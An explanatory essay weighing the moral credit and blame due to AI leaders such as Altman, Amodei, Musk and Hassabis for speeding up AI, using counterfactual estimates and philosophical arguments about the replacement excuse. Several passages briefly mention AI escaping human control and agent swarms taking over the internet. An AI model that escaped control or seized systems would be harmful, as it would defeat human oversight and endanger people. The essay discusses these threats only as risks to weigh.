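# Credit and blame for speeding up AI if the outcome is good

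## What is being judged when an AI leader is praised or blamed?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), acceleration means making AI reach a given level of capability sooner than it otherwise would have. Since about 2010 a fairly small number of people have founded the leading AI laboratories, raised money for them and pushed them to build larger systems sooner. A frontier AI leader is someone with real influence over the pace of a company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI systems. Several of these leaders say that AI could bring enormous benefits but could also escape human control.

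If an AI leader speeds AI up and AI goes well, many people would want to thank that person. But AI might have gone just as well without them, a year or two later and under other leaders, or it might have gone well only because a serious danger happened not to materialise. As of December 2026 nobody knows how AI will turn out, so any verdict on a named person has to be conditional on the outcome.

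### The act, the person and the result

A man collapses at home with chest pain. His sister drives him to hospital at twice the speed limit and runs two red lights. He arrives safely, the doctors treat him, and nobody on the road is hurt.

The result is good, but whether she acted rightly depends on facts settled before she arrived, such as how busy the streets were and how soon an ambulance could have come. If the schools were just letting out, many people would say she should not have driven so fast, even though it worked. They might still think well of her, because she was frightened for her brother and took no pleasure in the speed.

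If the doctors say he would have recovered just as well had he arrived ten minutes later, she still deserves thanks for driving him, but her speeding put strangers in danger and did not help him. In the same way, an AI leader could deserve thanks for building something useful but not for building it sooner.

A person is causally responsible for what they bring about, but morally responsible for an action only if they stand in the right relation to it for others to hold them to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples of the difference. A young child can cause an outcome without being the kind of agent who can be held to account for it. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused the explosion, but may not be to blame if there was no reason to expect one. The same reasoning applies to good results. A leader whose product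 had a benefit that nobody foresaw would have caused the benefit without earning much praise for it.

Moral credit is the praise a person deserves for being morally responsible, at least in part, for something right or good. Reputation is what other people think of the person, which can be much better or worse than they deserve. Credit is harder to earn than blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that minor wrongs can reasonably attract blame, while minimally decent behaviour does not seem enough for praise. By that standard, a leader earns little credit just for not causing a disaster. Some conduct may deserve neither praise nor blame, and one person can deserve credit for a benefit and blame for the risk they took to achieve it.

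Judgements also differ in the evidence they use. An ex ante judgement assesses a choice by the evidence available when the person made it, while an ex post judgement also uses knowledge of how the choice turned out. In philosophy, the problem of moral luck is whether that later knowledge should change what someone deserves.

It is easy to confuse what the evidence supported at the time with what a leader was thinking, because people often explain their old choices years afterwards. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea of pausing AI in 2023 "made little sense back then", since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. That may be a sound argument about the evidence in 2023, but it is weaker evidence of what Amodei was thinking then, because he wrote it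 three years later.

### What would count as a good outcome

"AI turned out well" could mean at least three things, and a leader can do well by one of them and badly by another.

The minimum standard for a good outcome is that AI causes no catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. People in the industry often use the word for lesser harms. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be very bad, but it would not be a catastrophe in this sense if people regained control. Speeding up AI does not obviously help prevent a catastrophe, and it may leave less time for safety work.

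A higher bar is that AI brings large benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly raise economic growth. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. The case for speed is most direct here, because an earlier cure could save people who would otherwise die waiting for it. But if the cure would have come anyway, the leader who hastened it can claim credit only for the years gained, not for the cure itself.

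The last standard is that things go better than they would have under the likely alternative. AI leaders themselves rely heavily on it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, proposed a new AI project to Elon Musk. Altman thought humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Amodei argues similarly in his essay that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. A leader who argues this way could be right even if the outcome is fairly poor, provided the alternative would have been worse. By the same reasoning, a leader would deserve little credit for a very good outcome if a slower or different group of builders would have done better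 still.

### Who changed the pace, and how

Altman's proposal became OpenAI, which he now runs. He has affected the pace of AI mainly through the money he has raised and the size of the company he has built. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the journalist Kevin Roose's book on the AI leaders, which credits Altman with raising vast sums, turning a non-profit into a huge business and expanding faster than almost anyone.

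Musk supplied early money and urgency to OpenAI. When his co-founders planned to announce $100 million in funding, he told them to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. Fortune (2023) reported that he also helped recruit key researchers. He later started a rival company, xAI, while continuing to warn about AI's dangers.

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of its early language models, according to an event transcript in The Singju Post (2025). *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a blog post by henryaj, reproduces a second-hand account of that work. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them on a single new language model. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some argued for growing the models more gradually. Amodei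 insisted, with the backing of other leaders. The account is unusually useful for judging him because it describes him arguing against a slower option that was available. He then left and co-founded Anthropic, which also builds frontier models.

Demis Hassabis is harder to judge. He co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In VandeHei's summary, Hassabis doubted that simply making language models larger would advance the field as much as Altman and Amodei believed, and had expected scientists to develop AI in something like a closed laboratory. Yet according to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for OpenAI's founding, and the emails support this. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". So Hassabis may have sped up the field partly by frightening others into competing with him, though he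 presumably never sought that kind of causal responsibility.

Other executives matter too. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, makes the chips, and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Satya Nadella's Microsoft have backed AI development. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, stands out among the private funders because he had long warned that AI could kill everyone. Salon (2024) reported that Tallinn put $25 million into Anthropic and led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and treated this as a plain contradiction. His investment need not contradict his warnings if he expected Anthropic to be safer than its competitors, though that reasoning again depends on the alternative being worse.

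All of these are people at the top, or people with money. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that attention to chief executives hides the people who build the systems. An AI technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That was one person's guess, and the number has surely grown, but laboratories have behaved as if such people were very scarce. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's founding researchers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The competition continued in 2026, when Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

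Builders have real power when they act together, but much less individually. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff got him back by threatening to leave en masse. But the Brookings commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the budgets, and that others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign. A fair account would therefore give some of the credit or blame for the pace of AI development to a few hundred people unknown to the public, without assuming that any one of them could have changed it much alone.

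### From 2015 to autumn 2026

- December 2015: OpenAI (2015) announces itself as a non-profit with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Its stated aim is to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need to make a financial return.
- 2019: OpenAI sets up a for-profit unit, whose employees hold equity, according to The Decoder.
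- 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3.
- 2021: Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which brings language models to the general public.
- 2023: An open letter calls for a pause in the largest AI experiments. The laboratories carry on, and Musk launches xAI.
- 2025: Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on larger systems, and Altman and Musk expect AI to do most cognitive work within four years, as Pillay, in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, reported.
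- June 2026: Anthropic says it wants the option of a slowdown but declines to pause alone, Quartz (2026) reported, on the ground that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads.
- August 2026: Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive at Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet.
- September 2026: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that no laboratory has solved safety well enough to keep growing its models at top speed for much longer, a statement that Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes. On 12 September Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorse a slower pace within nine hours, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Zuckerberg and Huang reject a coordinated slowdown, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

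The same people therefore appear on both sides of the argument at different dates, which is one reason to judge particular choices before whole careers. Pressing for a bigger model in 2020 and asking for restraint in 2026 are separate acts. Asking for restraint is also different from slowing down. Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposes depend on the industry moving together.

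### What a verdict needs

To judge any of these choices, four facts are needed, and the public record is patchy on all of them.

The first is the person's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had they acted otherwise. A list of achievements is not enough to establish this, because a competitor might have done much of what a founder did six months later.

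Leaders can also be judged for risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, so a good outcome does not erase it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. That is one insider's personal estimate of the danger from AI as a whole. A leader who sped up AI is responsible for whatever part of that danger the speedup added, which nobody has measured.

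Anyone judging a leader also needs to establish what that leader knew. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *Praise and blame*, Aristotle held that praise and blame suit only voluntary actions, which a person does knowingly and by their own will. Emails from the time are better evidence of what leaders knew than later interviews. They show that within a month of OpenAI's launch, its founders had heard an objection to their plan to publish its work openly. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that the plan might increase the danger to the world, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew nearer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed.

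Finally, people judge a leader's motives. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that we praise and blame people largely for the attitudes their actions show towards others. We resent a deliberate injury more than an accidental one, and feel less gratitude for an accidental benefit. Motives are the hardest of these facts to recover. The emails are a partial selection, released through a lawsuit and by one of the parties to it, but even these show mixed motives. In February 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the same message he told OpenAI to do whatever it took to hire the best people, or DeepMind would beat them. Either fear of concentrated power or a desire to win could explain the message.

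## Would advanced AI have come at about the same time anyway?

People who call AI inevitable can mean that somebody would have built it eventually, or that somebody would have built it at about the same time. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger, but only the second is relevant to whether anyone sped AI up.

### The case for inevitability

In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Later writers have collected more examples. According to the web essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, three other people independently discovered the photographic process that made Louis Daguerre famous, and two scientists separately predicted Neptune's existence in 1846.

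The usual explanation is that an invention becomes fairly easy once its ingredients exist. Nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, but after that many people could try. If any one of them had given up, another would probably have succeeded soon.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, apply this reasoning to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They note that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that scientific discoveries are normally made independently by more than one person, and that only the exceptions need explaining. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses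 now.

Computing power has been the scarcest ingredient in AI, and its price has fallen steadily for decades. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In ten years, the same run would cost about $3 million. Only a few companies would risk $100 million, but thousands could risk $3 million, and it is hard to believe that all of them would decline.

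But by the same arithmetic, a company willing to pay four times as much as anyone else can do the run four years before its rivals can afford to.

Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. They take the short delay before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 as a sign that technologies appear almost as soon as they can. But OpenAI was pushing hard, and it is the company whose influence is in question. The short delay doesn't rule out a delay of five years without OpenAI.

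Their other historical evidence is that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. This is strong evidence that societies end up with similar technologies, but not that they do so at similar times. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on figurines, yet they had no carts when the Spanish arrived, about 5,000 years after carts had appeared in Europe and Asia.

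The authors say that attempts to block a technology "will only delay the inevitable", but that delay is what matters when judging an AI leader. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join Mechanize and help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if people can change when the technology arrives.

### Technologies that people held back or never found

Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. This is their answer to the objection that societies have turned down technologies before. They say the United States could neglect nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI, since nothing else could replace them and many countries built them despite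 international efforts to limit their spread.

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, collected cases on the other side in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). One is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The vaccine had no close substitute, and its benefit would not have taken a century to arrive, so the explanations that Barnett and colleagues give for nuclear power and cloning do not apply to it. Grace's list also includes geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans.

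The vaccine case shows that regulation and caution can hold back something very valuable for decades. It is a weaker guide to AI, because a strep vaccine gives a country no power over its neighbours. Grace answers that an AI its builders cannot control would give them no advantage either, so even a selfish competitor has reason to hold back. This is a good argument about what competitors ought to do, but it has been less accurate as a prediction, since several people who built frontier AI went ahead even though they believed it might escape control.

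Other critics say that people can choose which technologies to develop. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that society can steer which ones come first. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the argument for inevitability ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Both may be right about what humanity could do, but counterfactual impact depends on what people would have done. Between 2015 and 2025, AI companies and governments coordinated very little on the pace of AI.

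Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, makes a more mathematical objection. Michael Nielsen is a physicist who wrote an early textbook on neural networks, attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and declined any further involvement with the company. He accepts that simple technologies may be nearly inevitable, and that sometimes even their timing may be. But each new technology can combine with all the others, so the number of possible inventions grows far faster than anyone's ability to try them. For example, 100 components can form 4,950 pairs, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. Nielsen concludes that "almost all possible technologies will never be invented", and that ideas and institutions determine which ones people find.

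Nielsen's argument is convincing for obscure inventions. Human-level AI is different because thousands of people want it and there may be many ways to build it, so people will probably succeed if they keep trying. The argument therefore applies more to what kind of AI people build than to whether they build it. If he is right, a leader who changed the design of advanced AI may have had a more lasting effect than one who changed when it arrived.

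### Estimating one company's effect

The simplest estimate of how much a leading company has sped up AI is its lead over the next company. If a rival reaches the same capability 4 months after the leader, then without the leader that capability would apparently have arrived only 4 months later.

Competitors have usually matched a leading AI model within a few months to a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic took until early 2024 to release models that matched it. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. According to henryaj, a Chinese laboratory released a freely downloadable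 model later in 2026 that was nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

None of these figures gives the exact gap between the two leading companies in December 2026. Companies also keep models private for months, so release dates are only a rough guide to that gap.

The larger problem is that rivals respond to the leader. They raise more money and hire more people because the leader has shown what is possible and because they are afraid of losing. Without the leader they would have been slower, so the gap between the leader and its rivals can be too low an estimate of how much the leader sped up AI.

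Suppose the rival reaches a capability 4 months after the leader, and the leader's example sped up the rival's work over the three years before that. Without the leader, the rival would have worked at 80% of its actual speed. Those 36 months of work would then have taken 36 ÷ 0.8 = 45 months, so the rival would have finished 9 months later than it did. The leader therefore brought the capability forward by 4 + 9 = 13 months, not just the 4 months between the two arrivals.

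In general, if the gap is *g* months, the leader's influence lasted *T* months, and the rival would have moved at a fraction *s* of its actual speed, the acceleration is *g* + *T*(1/*s* − 1). With the same gap and the same three years, the answer changes a great deal with the rival's speed:

| Rival's speed without the leader | Rival's arrival | Acceleration due to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 110% of actual speed | about 3 months earlier | less than 1 month |
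| 100% | unchanged | 4 months |
| 90% | 4 months later | 8 months |
| 80% | 9 months later | 13 months |
| 60% | 24 months later | 28 months |

People can measure the gap between the leader and its rival, but they can't observe how fast the rival would have moved without the leader.

The top row of the table is a real possibility, because a leader can also discourage rivals. Willison (2026) reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A leader also employs people who would otherwise work for its rivals. Ilya Sutskever left Google to join OpenAI, and Google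 might have moved faster if he had stayed.

The estimate can also be too high because chips would have kept improving during the extra 13 months. The delayed rival would have had better equipment than the leader did, so the models that followed might have been delayed by less than 13 months.

The calculation is also for a whole company, and one person's effect is usually smaller. If Altman had never run OpenAI, someone else probably would have, so his effect is the difference between OpenAI under him and OpenAI under that other person. That difference was probably larger in the early years, when there were few candidates. Altman told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him about it (quoted in Fortune, 2025). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.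 Altman has some interest in making his younger self look bold, but few people were raising money for AGI at the time.

### GPT-3 and the decision to build bigger

GPT-3 is probably the best evidence that a small group changed when advanced AI would arrive. A few researchers had found that language models improve predictably as they grow, a pattern called scaling laws. A company could therefore forecast roughly how much better a much larger model would be before paying for it. As henryaj argues, this made spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training much less risky, and it is not obvious that anyone else was about to spend that much. He also admits that all of this might have happened anyway.

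Model size gives a crude estimate of how early GPT-3 arrived. Researchers measure size in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. A year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion, about eleven times as many. If the largest models had kept growing at that rate, one with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have appeared around the end of January 2021. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, about eight months ahead of that trend.

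The eight-month estimate could easily be wrong, because it relies on a trend drawn from only two models and size is only a rough measure of ability. It may also be too low, since OpenAI had set the pace with GPT-2 and Microsoft was already its partner. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver both announced models larger than GPT-3 within a year of its publication. This seems to be only limited evidence that such models would have come anyway, because both companies could see that GPT-3 worked and might not have spent the money without that proof.

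Amodei's personal share is harder to estimate. If he had lost the argument over using all of OpenAI's new chips on one model, the company would probably still have built something like GPT-3, but later. He sped up OpenAI by the length of that delay, and sped up its rivals by whatever time they would have lost waiting for proof that such a large model was worth building.

### ChatGPT and the rush that followed

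When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was not far ahead of what other companies could do. According to henryaj, Anthropic had already given a first version of its assistant, Claude, to a private group of testers. A competitor could therefore have launched something similar within months, and that short gap alone suggests that OpenAI's release made little difference.

Fortune (2023) described a "gold rush" after ChatGPT's launch that led Altman to focus on fundraising and selling products rather than research. Musk was "furious" at ChatGPT's success, according to another Fortune (2023) article, and he founded xAI the following year. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Two months before the launch, Altman had hoped that giving away a small model would make it harder for new competitors to raise money, but ChatGPT showed investors how large the market was,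 and they invested heavily.

OpenAI had argued for releasing AI gradually so that society could adapt to each model. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that following this plan would mean waiting until society had fully adapted to one model before releasing another. An early release followed by such a long wait might not have hastened more advanced AI at all. But OpenAI helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and released GPT-4 in March.

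There is still a limit on how much of this to attribute to ChatGPT, because some company would probably have launched a popular chatbot before long and started the same rush. Suppose the rush had started a year later and the field had moved at half speed in the meantime. The field would have done six months' work in that year, so later models would have arrived about six months late. At 80% speed, the delay would have been a little over two months. On these assumptions, despite the dramatic reaction to ChatGPT, it sped AI up by about two to six months.

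### Anthropic's entry

Anthropic spent its first years behind OpenAI. Without Anthropic, the leading model of 2022 would have appeared at about the same time, so the company could then speed AI up mainly by attracting money and putting pressure on OpenAI. Its founders might also have sped AI up just as much if they had stayed at OpenAI. Once Anthropic began to lead the field, its lead over the next company also added to how much it sped AI up.

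In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can draw its competitors towards safer practices, and that this works best when the company is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Chief executives rarely volunteer a drawback of their own strategy, so the admission is good evidence that Anthropic has sped AI up, though Amodei doesn't say by how many months. He also claims that Anthropic has lowered the overall risk from AI, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Those claims favour his company, so they need more support than his word.

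Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The pretraining delay could slow the field by less than six weeks. A rival four weeks behind, for example, would still reach the next level four weeks after Anthropic would have, so the field would be delayed by only four weeks. That delay would be longer if rivals took the chance to slow down as well.

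The same reasoning applies between countries. henryaj suggests that American companies' race to stay ahead of China may have provoked the Chinese effort they feared. The strong Chinese model of 2026 is equally consistent with that suggestion and with the view that China would have built such models anyway.

### People who sped AI up by warning about it

Some of the people who may have sped up AI were trying to prevent a disaster. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023). Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took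 AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman also said that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a repost of a Bloomberg newsletter. Yudkowsky said he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment.

Much of what Altman described did happen, whether or not he was joking. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, the investor Peter Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes Yudkowsky as a major influence on Thiel's early AI investments. Yudkowsky also helped convince Musk that the danger was real, and Musk later co-founded OpenAI. Not all of this influence came from warnings, though. Hagey notes that Yudkowsky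 at first advocated hastening superhuman AI and later turned against it.

A warning could have this effect because, to persuade people that AI might overpower humanity, Yudkowsky had to persuade them that such AI was possible and would be immensely powerful. A listener could accept all of that and decide to build it before someone worse did. That response horrified Yudkowsky, who later said that he cried by himself late at night after OpenAI was created.

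Safety research can speed AI up too. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it to make AI do what people want. According to henryaj, it also turned models that merely continued text into helpful assistants, and so became essential to the products that followed. Nielsen believes that nearly all safety research at the leading companies also serves their business goals, and that much of it speeds up AI.

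Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did *more than anyone else* to speed up AI is much less certain than the events behind it. Altman knows better than anyone why he started OpenAI, but he also had a motive to share responsibility for it with one of its fiercest critics. He also didn't compare Yudkowsky's influence with that of others, including his own, as the claim would require.

Even a rough estimate of Yudkowsky's effect requires several guesses. If OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by 13 months, and there was a one-in-four chance that nobody would have founded it or anything like it without him, then his expected effect through OpenAI was about three months. He may also have sped up AI through DeepMind, but the two effects can't simply be added, because Musk helped found OpenAI partly out of fear of DeepMind.

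## Does "someone else would have done it" cancel credit and blame?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make ChatGPT possible, told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

The replacement excuse is the claim that a person is not to blame for something because someone else would have done the same. Even if someone else would have done what an AI leader did, the leader may still be to blame. If the excuse does remove the blame, it may also remove the credit the leader would get if AI turns out well.

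Sam Altman made a similar argument in his May 2015 email to Elon Musk about getting ahead of Google. The full text is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the 50 or so best researchers, and he wanted the technology to belong to the world.

In his November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei makes the stronger claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist.

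### Making no difference and keeping out someone worse

Hinton excuses himself by saying that his work made no difference in the end, while Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it has made a large difference for the better. Altman's email contains both ideas, since he thought that AI would arrive whatever he did but that it mattered who built it first.

An AI company's leader can consistently say "someone else would have done it" about one effect of their work and "we made a difference" about another, but not both about the same effect. If the leader argues that a replacement would have been more reckless, then it matters who runs the company, and the leader also has to answer for the other differences they made, which may include speed. Someone who says "AI was coming anyway, and we made it safer" still needs to say whether it came sooner because of them.

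The excuse is also easy to apply to the wrong date. In 2026 an AI leader can truthfully say that several rivals would carry on if their company stopped. In 2015 there were far fewer rivals. A founder can cite the current competition to explain a decision made in 2026, but not to excuse an earlier decision that helped create it.

### The weapons scientist

The best-known discussion of this excuse is a 1975 essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the essay's Polish edition, begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not.

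Glover points out that if this excuse justifies the scientist, it justifies almost anybody. There is always someone willing to work as a hired killer, a concentration camp guard or a police torturer, and most people would not accept the excuse from any of them. But if only an act's consequences matter, it is hard to say what is wrong with the excuse.

According to Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover holds that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. His main reply to the scientist is that such acts are rarer than they seem. If the scientist refuses the job, he can look for more useful research that the person who takes it instead might never have done. His refusal might also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job in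 order to do it slowly could also harm him, because a person who lies at work every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

Glover admits that these side effects do not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by accepting the job. Glover contrasts him with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal the public would notice. The people who run AI companies are much more like Russell. If one of them had refused to build larger models and said why, investors, governments and other researchers would have heard about it. So the replacement excuse is weaker for a famous chief executive than for a junior engineer, even if a company could replace either within a week.

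Glover also describes "spirals", in which one person's choice affects the next person's. For example, when some people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop too. The race between AI companies may work the same way, so one founder's decision could have a much bigger effect than the work of their own company.

Another version of the excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. When the bandits return a week later, they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home believing he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree,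 each person is responsible for a fraction of it, which in this case is one whole lunch per bandit.

The pace of AI is a matter of degree too. Suppose 300 engineers together bring advanced AI forward by 300 days. On average, each has brought it forward by one day, and that day counts even if nobody could notice it. But this reasoning only works if the engineers' efforts added up. If their company could have replaced any of them with someone just as good, removing one engineer would not have delayed AI by even a day.

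### George and the more eager chemist

Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes a chemist called George who cannot find work and has small children to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he turns the job down, it will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably work harder on the research than George would.

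A utilitarian, who wants whatever produces the most well-being overall, would tell George to take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Bernard Williams objected that this leaves out an idea most people hold, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do. He connected this idea with integrity, because George's opposition to chemical weapons is hardly a commitment if he has to weigh it as just one preference among everybody's. Williams was objecting to how utilitarians reach their answer, and Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) notes that he did not say George must refuse.

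In another of his cases, a captain is about to have 20 captives shot, but offers to free 19 of them if a visitor, Jim, shoots the other. Jim has a much stronger reason to take part than George does, because he can be fairly sure of saving 19 people, while George can only hope to delay the research somewhat. An AI leader who takes part to keep out someone worse is usually in George's position, because the benefit is uncertain and hard to measure.

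Most AI leaders have a weaker case than George. The argument for George taking the job depends on his doing it with less enthusiasm than his replacement would. A founder who recruits the best researchers in the field and buys every chip available is more like the other chemist. On speed, the argument then counts against the founder, who has to claim to be better in some other way, such as safety.

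George would also be filling an existing job, whereas Altman was proposing a new laboratory. Google did not stop working on AI when OpenAI opened, so the right comparison is between Google working alone and Google competing with OpenAI.

Suppose one careless company is building advanced AI by itself, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company joins in, with a 5% risk and an even chance of finishing first, and only the first to finish matters. If the careless company carries on as before, the overall risk falls to 7.5%. But the competition may make it hurry. If its risk rises to 15%, the overall risk is back to 10%, and if it rises any higher, the careful company has made the world more dangerous. This assumes that the careful company's own risk stays at 5% despite the competition.

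Amodei answers that a careful company can make its rivals *more* careful. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses something like market pressure to spread them. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. In the example above, if the careful company's influence cut its rival's risk to 7%, the overall risk would fall to 6%.

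The pressure comes partly from recruitment. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people who considered joining Anthropic chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

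The mechanism is plausible, given how scarce top researchers are. But rivals who are "more interested" in a practice may not adopt it, and Amodei doesn't say how many practices rivals took up or how much danger this removed. He does mention that Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. A White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. This is some evidence that an example can spread, though it spread through the government as well as through competition. To establish his larger claim, he would need to show that Anthropic's example removed more danger than the company added by speeding up the field.

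Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. This commitment is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with the replacement excuse. Rivals would still be there after Anthropic stopped, so if their presence were a complete excuse, Anthropic would have no need to stop.

### When several people are each enough

Sometimes other people do the same thing, rather than just being ready to. Kagan (2011) describes a common problem of this kind, where many people acting the same way produce a bad result, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference.

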